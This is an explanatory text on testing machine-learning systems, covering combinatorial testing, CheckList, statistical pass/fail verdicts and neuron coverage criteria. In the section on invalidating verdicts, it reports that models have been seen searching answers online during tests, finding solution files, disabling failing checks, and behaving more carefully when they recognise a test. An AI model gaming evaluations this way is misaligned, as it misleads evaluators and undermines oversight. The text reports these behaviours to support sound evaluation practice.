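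The usual argument for stopping at small values of t comes from conventional software. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute NIST, reports that one or two factors caused most of the failures in its studies and that progressively fewer failures needed three or more. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) had seen no failure that needed seven factors. In a web server, about 40% of failures came from a single value, such as an overlong file name. NIST therefore considers testing all 4-way to 6-way combinations almost as good as testing every possible combination. These findings come from programs that people wrote, in which a failure often depends on a few explicit conditions in the code. They may not hold for a neural network whose output depends on every pixel.

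Wan and Wang's results suggest that pairwise sets are useful for such models but miss many failures. Of the questions that had passed with each change applied alone, 29% for Qwen2.5-VL and 26% for Qwen3-VL failed under at least one of the 400 combinations, although fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests failed. Across the four models, pairwise sets of 25 combinations found 51% to 57% of the affected questions on average. Random choice would have found 40% to 46%, and starting with the strongest changes found 61% to 68%. Among methods that needed no earlier results from the model under test, the best was to start with the combinations on which the other three models had failed most often. It found 66% to 80%.

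A tester who needs only average accuracy can predict it for large combinations of changes from the results of smaller ones. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) ran classifiers on inputs with one or two changes, such as blur and zoom, and trained a second model on the results to predict accuracy under three or four. If three changes reduced accuracy to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and acted independently, accuracy under all three would be the product of those figures, about 0.50. Changes often interact, so the researchers trained a model instead of multiplying. The model's error in predicting average accuracy was below 7%, and using it reduced the number of test runs by 60% to 80%. It cannot predict failures on individual inputs, such as which pedestrian a detector will miss.

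### Choosing the factors

All of these figures depend on which factors the tester chooses. Pixels do not work as factors, as Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl point out in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 of them, which gives too many combinations to test, and a single pixel means nothing by itself. Testers instead use conditions that people can name, and they have to divide continuous ones, such as distance, into ranges. Outputs can also be factors. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes a method for classifiers that give an image several labels. It tests combinations of labels, such as a pedestrian and a dog in the same picture.

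Cody and colleagues show how much the choice of factors matters. They trained a network on upright handwritten digits, tested it on rotated ones, and described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, the density of the ink, and the image's region in a map that a second network had learned. At a rotation of 45 degrees, the classifier read 49% of the images correctly when every pair of their factor values had occurred in the training data, and only 18% when at least one pair was new. But when the researchers left out the learned region, coverage had no relation to error, because rotating a digit hardly affects its loops or density. A tester using only the simple factors would have reported good coverage on images that the network mostly misread.

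### CheckList

Testers of language systems need another way to divide up the inputs, because language has no obvious counterpart to weather and distance. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) proposed CheckList, a grid with the abilities a task requires as rows and kinds of test as columns. It is the starting point for behavioural test suites in this field. Researchers had already built special test sets for difficult language, but CheckList also covers sentences that ought to be easy, and its grid works for many tasks.

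The suggested abilities are vocabulary, taxonomy (synonyms and opposites), robustness to typing errors and irrelevant changes, recognising names, fairness, the order of events, negation, coreference (whom "she" refers to), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logic. Testers can add others. For each ability, CheckList has three kinds of test:

- A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple inputs with known answers. The template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}" produces sentences such as "I didn't love the food", all of which a program that judges sentiment should call negative. Two negations, two verbs and three things already make 12 sentences. Google's commercial program failed 76.4% of the cases in this test.
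- An *invariance test* changes the input in a way that should not affect the answer. One replaces the place name in a tweet to an airline, for instance turning a wish to fly to Cuba into a wish to fly to Canada.
- A *directional expectation test* states which way the output may move. If the tester adds "You are lame." to a tweet, the sentiment score must not become more positive by more than 0.1.

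The last two are metamorphic relations, so they work on unlabelled text. Ribeiro and colleagues ran the tests on three commercial programs, as they were in late 2019, and on two research models, BERT and RoBERTa. The figures are the percentages of cases that failed:

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
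| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Change a place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Add a negative phrase | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

Held-out accuracy had hidden these problems. BERT was right on 91.5% of the film-review sentences that contained a negation, yet it failed most cases of the second test in the table. BERT and RoBERTa beat human accuracy on a benchmark for spotting duplicate questions, but BERT wrongly labelled 98% of question pairs that differed only in "before" and "after" as duplicates, such as "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?" A larger BERT model that answered questions about a passage got every case wrong when the question contained a negation and the passage did not.

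A high failure rate on a template does not mean that users will see failures that often, since real reviews are longer and contain other clues. Some failures also result more from the requirement than from a fault in the model. BERT and RoBERTa failed more than 95% of the cases in which a sentence like "This aircraft is not private" should be labeled neutral, but their training data had only positive and negative labels.

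Ribeiro and colleagues also studied whether CheckList helps testers. They spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for one of the commercial programs, which the company already tested extensively. The team thought of about 30 tests, had time to implement about 20, and found many bugs it had not known about.

In a more controlled study, 18 people with experience in language processing each spent two hours testing BERT on detecting duplicate questions. The six who worked unaided wrote 5.8 tests on average and found 2.2 bugs they rated serious enough to fix. Six others received the list of abilities, and they wrote 10.2 tests and found 5.5 such bugs. The last six received the list and the template tools. They wrote 13.5 tests and found 6.2 such bugs, with 198 cases per test compared with 5 to 7 in the other groups. Most of the gain came from the list, and the 40-fold increase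 in cases per test added little. The groups were small and participants rated their own findings, though an outsider's ratings gave nearly the same totals.

### Test suites for language-model applications

CheckList's examples come from programs with a single fixed task, but many applications now consist of a general language model and a *prompt*, the written instructions for its task. The prompt is both the program and the nearest thing to a specification, so a tester can derive test cases from it. *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to extract concrete rules from a prompt and write tests for them. For example, if a prompt requires one word from a fixed list, a test can supply an awkward input and check that the output is still on the list. The researchers generated tests for 22 prompts and judged the tests by whether they could make four models produce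 invalid output. The same tests can reveal what breaks when someone rewords the prompt or switches models.

Judging the answers from such suites often costs more than running them. *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (2025) reports that, on 46 prompt templates, choosing inputs that differed from those already tested found more failures within a limited budget.

Language models also write tests for conventional programs. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) compared several models and three prompts by how many planted faults the resulting suites caught. No prompt was best in every case, and the choice of model had an effect 3.9 times as large as the choice of prompt. Some suites did not run. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Large Language Models* (2026), where models generated tests from diagrams of a system's behaviour, the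 outcome could depend on details of wording. Writing "quick_random" instead of "quick random" raised every model's success rate, and GPT models at first wrote Python scripts instead of the tests themselves.

Testers should treat tests generated by a language model as drafts, because a model that misreads a requirement can write a test that requires the wrong behaviour. A related model may then pass that test by making the same mistake.

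### Building and maintaining the suite

Templates suit short texts. For images, a tester can use recorded data or a simulator. Recordings resemble real use, but they may lack some conditions, such as foggy nights, and the weather may not be labelled. *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (2026) proposes automatically labelling the conditions in a test set, finding the rare ones, and filling the gaps with generated images.

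A simulator can produce any combination on demand and gives the pedestrian's exact position, but it is limited to what it contains. In the catalogue for SMIRK's simulator, for example, all the children were boys and all the road workers were men. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) combines covering arrays for factors with a few values, such as the type of car, with automatic search over continuous ones.

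The labels need written rules. SMIRK's rules require the box around a pedestrian to contain the whole person and to be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains them. Without such a rule, a change of labeller could look like a change in the detector. The developers also divided the eight human figures among the datasets. The network trained on three figures, and two others appeared only in the developers' own tests. The child, the construction worker and a woman in business clothes appeared only in the final, independent test. If the same figures had been in every dataset, the network could have passed the tests by recognising them.

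Testers should keep inputs, labels, templates and scripts under version control and record which model produced each result. Otherwise, when a score rises from 92% to 94%, they can't tell whether the model improved or somebody corrected the labels. For a language-model application, the record should include the prompt, the exact model version and the sampling settings, since a supplier may replace the model even when the application's code stays the same.

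Developers repeat a *regression test* after a change to check that what used to work still works. Axis runs regression suites of different sizes, some whenever developers merge new code, some every night and some every week. It tests the algorithms both alone and on the camera hardware. Missed people and false counts are equally bad for its purpose, so its main score is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of counted people who were real and R is the share of real people counted. The team calculates F1 separately for each scene because an improvement in one shopping mall could hide a decline in another.

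Retraining makes regression tests harder to interpret than for ordinary code. A new model may have the same overall accuracy as the old one but fail on different images, so developers need to decide which cases every new model must pass. Past failures are good candidates. But if developers add those images to the training data, a pass may show only that the model has memorised them, so the suite needs new images of the same conditions.

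## Turning a quality requirement into a pass or fail verdict

A customer who asks for a "reliable" pedestrian detector has not yet given the tester anything to measure. Before a test can pass or fail, somebody has to settle five things:

- the *attribute*, or which kind of quality the customer means;
- the *population*, or all the inputs for which the claim should hold;
- the *metric* that turns outputs into a number;
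- the *threshold* that the number has to reach;
- the *confidence*, or how sure the tester has to be that the system would reach the threshold on the whole population and not only on the cases in the suite.

SMIRK's requirement that the network identify pedestrians within 80 m with an accuracy of 93% settles the first four. The fifth needs some statistics.

### What "reliable" can mean

ISO/IEC 25059 is a *quality model* for AI systems, a standard list of defined attributes. The published edition is ISO's *Software engineering* (2023). National standards bodies finished voting on a draft of the second edition in March 2026, and the European committee CEN lists July 2027 as the publication date for its version.

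That draft, CEN's *Software engineering* (2025), divides the quality of a product into nine characteristics: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. Each has several parts. Reliability has five, and a tester could check each of them on a pedestrian detector:

| Part of reliability | A possible test |
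|---|---|
| Faultlessness | The software runs for 1,000 hours of normal driving without an error |
| Availability | The detector is working whenever the car is moving |
| Fault tolerance | The detector keeps working when the camera delivers a corrupted image |
| Recoverability | The detector restarts within a second of a power cut |
| Robustness | The detector finds as many pedestrians in rain as in clear weather |

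A customer who calls a detector reliable may simply mean that it recognises pedestrians. The draft lists this under functional suitability as *functional correctness*, the degree to which a system gives correct results with the precision needed. According to a note to the definition, machine-learning systems do not usually achieve it in all observed circumstances.

The draft adds six parts to the general model for software, including robustness and *intervenability*, the degree to which an operator can step in quickly enough to prevent harm. It defines robustness as maintaining functional correctness "under any circumstances". No finite suite can test that, so the tester has to name the circumstances. Fairness comes under a separate model, for quality in use.

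The quality model is most useful as a checklist for finding attributes missing from the requirements. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 25058, provides ways to measure the attributes. It is also under revision, according to ISO's *Systems and software engineering*. The threshold for passing has to come from what the system is for.

### Margins of error

Suppose the detector identifies 380 of 400 pedestrians, or 95%. Another 400 would probably give a slightly different score. If p is the measured accuracy and n is the number of independent cases, an approximate 95% *confidence interval* for the true accuracy is

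p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

Here the margin is ±2.1 percentage points, so the interval runs from 92.9% to 97.1%. If testers drew many suites of 400 at random from the same population and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

Whether the detector meets SMIRK's 93% requirement depends on the rule for passing. It passes easily if only the score has to be at least 93%, but narrowly fails if the whole interval does. The stricter rule is a sensible precaution, because a detector with a true accuracy of exactly 93% would get at least 380 of 400 right about 7% of the time. But a tester who picks the rule after seeing the score can produce either verdict. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, calls it best practice to agree on the objectives and the method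 before collecting any data.

The stricter rule also makes it harder for a good system to pass. A detector with a true accuracy of 95% would need to be tested on roughly 1,000 cases to have an 80% chance of passing. Calculating the required number of cases in advance is called *power analysis*. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases.

Most test suites have too few cases for each subgroup. If 40 of the 400 pedestrians are children and the detector finds 38 of them, the accuracy is again 95%, but the same formula gives a margin of ±6.8 points. The upper end would be 101.8%, which is impossible, because the approximation is rough for so few cases. An exact calculation gives 83.1% to 99.4%, so this result is not enough to show that the detector meets a 93% requirement for children. The hip-fracture detector's 90.0% on 38 subtle fractures is also uncertain, with an approximate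 margin of ±9.5 points.

### Rare failures

The formula doesn't work when a system passes every test, because it gives a margin of zero. Instead, a tester can calculate the chance of n independent passes in a row, which is (1 − f)ⁿ if the true failure rate is f. A system that fails on 1% of inputs has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent cases in a row, so after 300 straight passes, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit is 3/n, so showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million cases without a failure.

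Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Traffic in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. If R is the chance of completing one mile without a fatal failure and C is the required confidence, the number of failure-free miles needed is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

With R = 0.9999999891 and C = 0.95, n is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The automotive industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, which would reduce the distance to 64 million miles. Requiring 99% confidence would raise it to 422 million.

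These figures assume that nobody dies. A single death would raise the distance needed for 95% confidence to about 435 million miles. If the cars' death rate were about the same as the human rate, estimating it to within 20% would take around 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths. The same fleet would need 400 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot show before release that such cars are safe enough in terms of deaths and injuries.

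Waymo, which operates robotaxis in several American cities, has since driven almost the first of these distances, mostly by carrying passengers rather than by testing before release. It reports more than 270 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026 (Waymo, 2026). Reaching the full distance would still not complete the demonstration, which requires those miles to be free of deaths. The demonstration also assumes that the fleet is one unchanging system, but the software has presumably changed many times.

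More frequent events give much firmer results over the same distance. Waymo calculates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction. That is about 3 crashes instead of 58, a difference far too large to be chance. However, the result applies only to the kind of driving Waymo does, which Quartz (2026) notes is limited to city roads the company has already mapped.

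### Repeated runs

Testers can reduce the variation between a chatbot's runs by setting its *temperature*, the randomness of its word choice, to zero. NAAIMES warns that some variation remains even then, for example because of how the provider groups requests for processing. It recommends running each test item several times.

The tester then has to choose how to combine the runs, and this choice can affect the verdict more than the model does. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly on each run, independently of the others, and the tester runs it five times. The chance that at least one answer is right, called *pass@5*, is 99.97%. The chance that most are right is 94%, and the chance that all five are right is 33%. Pass@5 may suit a programmer who can check five suggestions and keep one that works. The 80% figure is the relevant one for a patient who asks about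 a dose once, and the 33% figure is more relevant to a hospital that needs the same question answered correctly every time.

Repeated runs also make a suite look larger than it is. A tester who runs 40 prompts ten times each has 400 outputs, but if the model always passes 38 of the prompts and always fails the other two, the extra runs have added nothing. The margin of error is still that of 40 cases. In general, with k prompts and m runs of each, the results are worth about

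km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases, where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. If ρ is 0.5, the 400 outputs are worth about 73 cases, and the margin at 95% accuracy is ±5.0 points. Even a million runs per prompt would only reduce it to ±4.8, while 400 different prompts, run once each, give ±2.1. The extra runs are still useful for finding out how much the model varies on a given prompt. For estimating how it will do on other prompts, the money is usually better spent on new ones.

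The same applies to any test cases that resemble each other. Successive video frames of one pedestrian are not independent, and neither are 1,000 sentences generated from one CheckList template.

### What can invalidate a verdict

A confidence interval accounts only for random error in sampling from the population that the tester sampled. If all the test images show daylight, adding another 10,000 daylight images will narrow the interval but leave the accuracy at night unknown.

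Test suites built to cover combinations of conditions deliberately don't match how often those conditions occur in use. For example, if a detector finds 98% of pedestrians in clear weather and 70% in fog, it would score 84% on a suite with equal numbers of clear and foggy images. On roads where 2% of encounters happen in fog, it would find 97.4%. Only the second figure estimates performance in use. To get it from the balanced suite, the tester has to weight the result for each condition by how common that condition is. The fog result should still have its own threshold, because a detector that misses 30% of pedestrians in fog may be unacceptable however rare fog is.

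*Leakage* of test cases into the training data is a particular danger for language models, because much of their training text comes from the web, where many test questions and answers are public. NAAIMES recommends keeping questions or answers private. The guide also gives examples of models searching for answers online during the test, finding solution files left in the test environment, and disabling checks that would have failed.

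Tuning to the suite is a slower form of leakage, and it can happen even if the model never trains on a test case. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on the same 200 questions, and the model's true accuracy is 80% with each prompt. If the prompts' errors were unrelated, the best prompt would score about 85% on average, by luck. In practice, prompts fail on many of the same questions, so the gain would be smaller, but the best score would still overstate the model's accuracy. NAAIMES calls tuning on the data used for the final result one of the most common and consequential mistakes in getting a model to show what it can do.

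The guide's remedy is to divide the questions into three separate sets. The tester uses two to five questions for first experiments, 70% to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30% only once, for the result. This makes small suites much less informative. With 400 questions, about 100 would be left for the result, and the margin of error at 95% accuracy would rise from ±2.1 to ±4.3 percentage points. The guide treats the percentages as a rule of thumb and accepts a smaller tuning share when there are plenty of questions. For a pass or fail verdict, it makes sense to work out the size of the final set first and tune on the rest.

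A model may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests that it is being tested, for instance by following safety rules more carefully than it does with real users. Adding test cases does not fix this, because if the model recognises all of them, the result is only a more precise estimate of how it behaves in tests. NAAIMES tells testers to report any case in which a model mentions that it may be in a test, and to discuss how this could affect the result. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and the guide describes measuring such recognition as an open research problem. It gives no figures for how often tuning or test recognition distorts results, so testers can use its warnings as a reason to look for both problems but not to correct a score.

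### What the standards ask of testers

ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, *Artificial intelligence* (November 2025), is the published version of the draft specification that recommends conventional test-design techniques for AI. It starts from risk, so testers first list what could go wrong, estimate how severe and how likely each problem is, and choose tests for the problems that matter most. For example, if the training data may not represent the people who will use a system, they test the data for representativeness. If a system's behaviour can change after release, they keep testing it in use.

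The specification requires testers to follow the general software-testing standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-2 and to document their work according to its companion, 29119-3. They must also decide how to treat each risk that testing can reduce. These requirements let an outsider check why the testers chose a test and what happened when they ran it, but they do not set the 93% threshold.

Conventional projects test single units of code first, then the connections between them, then the whole system. After the unit tests, ISO adds a level for testing the quality of the data and another for testing the model by itself. A system with several models needs both levels for each model. According to the specification, it is also essential to repeat the original model tests periodically after release, because a change in the incoming data can make an unchanged model perform worse.

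The NAAIMES guide is narrower and more practical. AISI, the British member institute, announced it in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) as the network's first guidance of this kind. The guide is for outside evaluators who run existing, automatically graded tests on language models, and it doesn't cover agents, the design of new tests or the interpretation of results. It advises evaluators to report the uncertainty of every result and, when a language model does the grading, to compare a representative sample of its grades with human judgements.

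The same model may have different capabilities depending on which company provides it, for example because one company stores the weights with less precision to save money. A pass therefore applies to the model as one provider served it in the week of the test. NAAIMES recommends recording the provider, model version and settings, keeping complete logs, and investigating if a small trial run gives results far from published ones. It also recommends reading transcripts of failed cases, since a low score can come from a misunderstood instruction or an answer in the wrong format.

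Few evaluators can do all of this, and the guide does not specify what they should do first. The French institute INESIA, whose advice AISI summarises, suggests starting with the decision that the test will inform and asking which results would change it. For the pedestrian detector, that could mean agreeing before the first run that a lower limit under 93% will delay the release.

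## Neuron coverage and its refinements

Margins of error and code coverage reports cannot show what a neural network's test suite has left out, so since 2017 researchers have proposed dozens of ways to measure coverage from the network's activations. These measures, called *coverage criteria*, usually list items to exercise, such as single neurons, pairs of neurons or whole paths through the network, and a test suite's score is the share of items it has exercised. Some newer criteria, such as surprise coverage and Neural Coverage, instead measure how new or varied the activations are.

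### Neuron coverage

The criterion of Pei and colleagues has one item per neuron. Let N be the set of neurons, T the set of test inputs, and out(n, x) the activation of neuron n for input x. With a threshold t,

NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|,

where the vertical bars mean the number of members of a set. The formula printed in the DeepXplore paper has "for all x", which would count only the neurons that every input activates, but the text makes it clear that one input is enough.

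Suppose that a tiny network takes two numbers between 0 and 1, x₁ and x₂, and has a layer of four neurons that replace negative sums with zero:

A = x₁, B = x₂, C = x₁ − x₂, D = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5.

Three test inputs give these activations:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the suite covers A, B and C but not D, which reaches 0.5 without exceeding it, so neuron coverage is 75%. No input can cover D at this threshold, because D's maximum value is 0.5, at (1, 1). At a threshold of 0.25, the same suite covers all four neurons, so coverage is 100%. At a threshold of zero, the single input (1, 0.6) is enough for 100%.

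The score also depends on scaling. Activations can have very different ranges in different layers, so Pei and colleagues rescaled them in some networks. For each input, they subtracted the smallest activation in the layer and divided the result by the difference between the largest and the smallest. In the tiny network, the input (0.1, 0) gives A and C an activation of 0.1, but rescaling turns both into 1. With rescaling, (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) together cover 75% of the neurons at a threshold of 0.75, whereas they cover none without it, even at a threshold of 0.25.

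*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu et al., 2018) objects to this scaling because a rescaled activation of 0.3 can mean something different for every input. It also objects to using one threshold for all neurons, because some have a high average activation that hardly varies, while others have a low average and vary a lot. A neuron whose activations are always small may never count as covered, whatever tests are run.

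Pei and colleagues measured neuron coverage on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with three networks of 52, 148 and 268 neurons. They counted a neuron as covered if it exceeded a threshold of 0.75 on at least one image. The full test set of 10,000 images covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons, respectively, while ten random images covered 32.7% of those in the smallest network. In networks that detect malicious PDF files, however, the full set of test files covered every neuron.

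The best argument for neuron coverage comes from an experiment with pairs of images. In the largest digit network, an image activated about 84 neurons. Two images of the same digit had 74 active neurons in common on average, and two images of different digits had 46. A second image therefore adds about 10 neurons to the coverage if it shows the same digit and about 38 if it shows a different one. So more varied images do give higher coverage, although a tester with labelled images could have seen this kind of variety from the labels.

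### Sections and boundaries

Ma and colleagues replaced the shared threshold with a separate range for each neuron. They run the training data through the network and record the lowest and highest activation of every neuron. *K-multisection neuron coverage* divides each range into k equal sections and counts those in which at least one test activation falls:

KMNC(T, k) = (number of sections covered in all neurons) / (k × |N|).

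If the training data for the tiny network included every corner of the unit square, the activation ranges are 0 to 1 for A, B and C and 0 to 0.5 for D. With k = 4, the four neurons have 16 sections in total. The three test inputs produce only the lowest and highest activation of each neuron, so they cover 8 of the 16 sections, or 50%. Covering all 16 takes at least seven inputs, including some with intermediate values, such as (0.7, 0.1).

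Two other criteria count activations outside the training range. Let U be the number of neurons that at least one test input pushes above their training maximum, and L the number that at least one pushes below their training minimum. *Neuron boundary coverage* and *strong neuron activation coverage* are

NBC(T) = (U + L) / (2 × |N|) and SNAC(T) = U / |N|.

Adding the input (2, 0) gives A and C an activation of 2, above their training maximum of 1. B outputs 0 and D outputs 0.5, both within their training ranges. Boundary coverage is therefore 2/8, or 25%, and strong-activation coverage is 2/4, or 50%. The number of covered sections stays at 8.

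Boundary coverage cannot exceed 50% in this network, because every neuron's training minimum is zero and no activation can go lower. Ma and colleagues think such neurons explain why the lower boundaries were usually harder to cover in their networks. A more serious problem is that the input (2, 0) lies outside the unit square. No input the network is supposed to handle can raise boundary coverage above zero, so a tester who aims for a high score will collect inputs that don't belong to the task.

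Training data do not contain every extreme, so ordinary inputs can cross the boundaries. In the largest digit network, the MNIST test images pushed 14.9% of the neurons above their highest activation on the 60,000 training images. When Ma and colleagues raised each limit by one standard deviation of the neuron's activations, the figure fell to 2.2%, so most of these neurons had exceeded their original limit by less than that.

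### The most active neurons

*Top-k neuron coverage* uses neither a threshold nor the training data. It counts the neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one test input:

TKNC(T, k) = (number of neurons ever in their layer's top k) / |N|.

In the tiny network, the input (0.9, 0.2) gives neurons A, B, C and D activations of 0.9, 0.2, 0.7 and 0, so A is the most active and C is second. For (0.2, 0.9), B is first and A is second. Together, the two inputs give 50% top-1 coverage and 75% top-2 coverage. D can never enter the top two, because A and B are both larger whenever D is above zero. A neuron with a small range may therefore never count toward this coverage, even if the network's answer depends on it.

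Ma and colleagues also count *top-k patterns*, the different combinations formed by the k most active neurons in each layer. They tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. With k = 1, a sample of 5,000 test images produced 4,999 different patterns in each of two large networks, so counting patterns was little different from counting images.

### One test set, many scores

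Ma and colleagues used the same three designs of digit network as Pei and colleagues, called LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5. These are the scores, in percent, for the full MNIST test set:

| Criterion | LeNet-1 (52 neurons) | LeNet-4 (148) | LeNet-5 (268) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 57.7 | 76.4 | 83.6 |
| K-multisection, 1,000 sections | 64.5 | 70.4 | 68.5 |
| K-multisection, 10,000 sections | 37.3 | 39.7 | 37.2 |
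| Boundary | 43.3 | 9.1 | 8.6 |
| Strong activation | 38.5 | 13.5 | 14.9 |
| Top-1 | 61.5 | 62.2 | 49.3 |
| Top-3 | 92.3 | 85.1 | 72.4 |

The same 10,000 images cover 9% of LeNet-4 by one criterion and 85% by another. The criterion also changes which network appears best tested. LeNet-5 has the highest neuron coverage but the lowest boundary and top-3 coverage.

Some of the scores are low partly because the number of images limits how many sections can be covered. Each image covers only one section of each neuron's range, so 10,000 images could cover all 10,000 sections only if every image landed in a different one. If the activations were spread uniformly at random over the range, the images would cover about 63% of the sections, so a score of 37% is less poor than it looks.

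### From aircraft software to pairs of neurons

None of the criteria so far measure how one neuron affects the next. To measure these effects, researchers turned to *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), which guidance for aviation software prescribes for the most critical programs. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) reports that the car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, also requires MC/DC for components at the highest risk level.

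A *decision* is a choice that the program makes, and its *conditions* are the yes-or-no facts on which the choice depends. Suppose that an aircraft should warn the pilot if it is flying low or descending steeply, and its landing gear is up. MC/DC requires the decision and every condition to take both values during testing. The tests must also show that each condition can change the decision by itself. Four of the eight possible combinations are enough:

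| Case | Flying low | Steep descent | Gear up | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | no | yes | no |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |

Cases 2 and 3 differ only in altitude, cases 3 and 4 only in descent, and cases 1 and 4 only in the landing gear. In each pair, the warning changes. Cases 1 and 2 are enough to give every condition and the decision both values, but a faulty program that checked only the landing gear would pass those two cases and fail case 3.

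Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, apply this idea to neurons in adjacent layers. A neuron is a decision, and the neurons in the layer before it are its conditions. Instead of yes or no, each neuron has a sign, which is positive if its sum is zero or more and negative if the neuron would replace the sum with zero. In *sign-sign coverage*, two test inputs cover a pair of neurons, i in one layer and j in the next, if

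- i has a different sign for the two inputs;
- every other neuron in i's layer keeps its sign;
- j has a different sign for the two inputs.

The score is the share of such pairs that the suite covers.

Suppose the next layer of the tiny network contains a neuron E with the sum C + D − 0.3. For the input (0.7, 0.6), C is 0.1, D's sum is −0.2 and E's sum is −0.2. For (1, 0.9), C is still 0.1, but D's sum is 0.4 and E's is 0.2. D's sum is the only one in the first layer that changes sign, and E's sum changes sign too, so the two inputs cover the pair (D, E).

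The parallel with aircraft software holds only loosely, because the other neurons only have to keep their signs, not their values. When the input changes from (0.8, 0.85) to (1, 0.95), C's sum rises from −0.05 to 0.05, D rises from 0.15 to 0.45, and E's sum rises from −0.15 to 0.2. C is the only neuron in its layer that changes sign, so the pair (C, E) counts as covered. But the increase in D alone would have been enough to make E positive. This comparison would not count under MC/DC, because another condition has changed as well.

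E could also change sign when no neuron in the previous layer does, simply because their values change. Sun and colleagues therefore define three more criteria, in which the tester decides how large a change in value has to be:

| Criterion | Neuron i | Other neurons in i's layer | Neuron j |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | changes sign | keep their signs | changes sign |
| Value-sign | changes in value, keeps its sign | keep their signs | changes sign |
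| Sign-value | changes sign | keep their signs | changes in value, keeps its sign |
| Value-value | changes in value, keeps its sign | keep their signs | changes in value, keeps its sign |

In their experiments, Sun and colleagues required j's value to at least double for sign-value coverage and to increase at least fivefold for value-value coverage. They call these choices experimental and set no minimum for the change in i.

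Sign-sign coverage is stricter than neuron coverage. A pair counts only if j is positive for one of the two inputs, so a suite that covers every pair also activates every neuron at a threshold of zero. The reverse does not hold. The single input (1, 0.6) activates all four neurons in the tiny network's first layer, but covering a pair takes two inputs.

Ordinary test inputs rarely change one neuron's sign without changing others in the same layer, so Sun and colleagues used a mathematical solver to construct inputs that do. They tested the method on ten small digit-recognition networks, each with three to five hidden layers of at most 99 neurons. The constructed suites covered between 86.7% and 100% of the neuron pairs, and the solver calls they timed took less than a second on average. Pairs deeper in the network were often harder to cover. When they included only the pairs with the ten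 strongest connections into each neuron, smaller suites achieved similar coverage.

For VGG-16, a large image classifier, Sun and colleagues switched to a faster search method that can fail to find inputs even when they exist. They ran it on 2,000 randomly chosen pairs of neuron groups.

### Important neurons and paths

Most criteria treat all neurons alike, although some neurons influence the output much more than others. Gerasimou and colleagues estimate this influence with *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which divides an output score among the neurons that produced it. Suppose a "cat" score of 8 comes from two neurons. One has an activation of 3 and a weight of 2, so its contribution, or relevance, is 6. The other has an activation of 1 and a weight of 2, so its relevance is 2. The method then divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to activation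 times weight, and continues layer by layer back to the input.

*Importance-driven coverage* uses the neurons with the highest total relevance over the training data. It groups each neuron's training activations into clusters, such as low, medium and high. An item is a combination of one cluster from every important neuron, and the score is the share of combinations that the test inputs produce. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of important neurons. *NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) used 12 important neurons when comparing this criterion with its own. If each had three clusters, there would be 3¹² = 531,441 combinations, and 10,000 images could cover at most 1.9% of them.

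*Path coverage* tracks neuron activations across several layers. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* describes an early version, DeepPath, which takes one neuron from each of several consecutive layers and records whether each is on or off. With 1,000 neurons per layer, three layers contain a billion such paths, each with eight possible on-off combinations.

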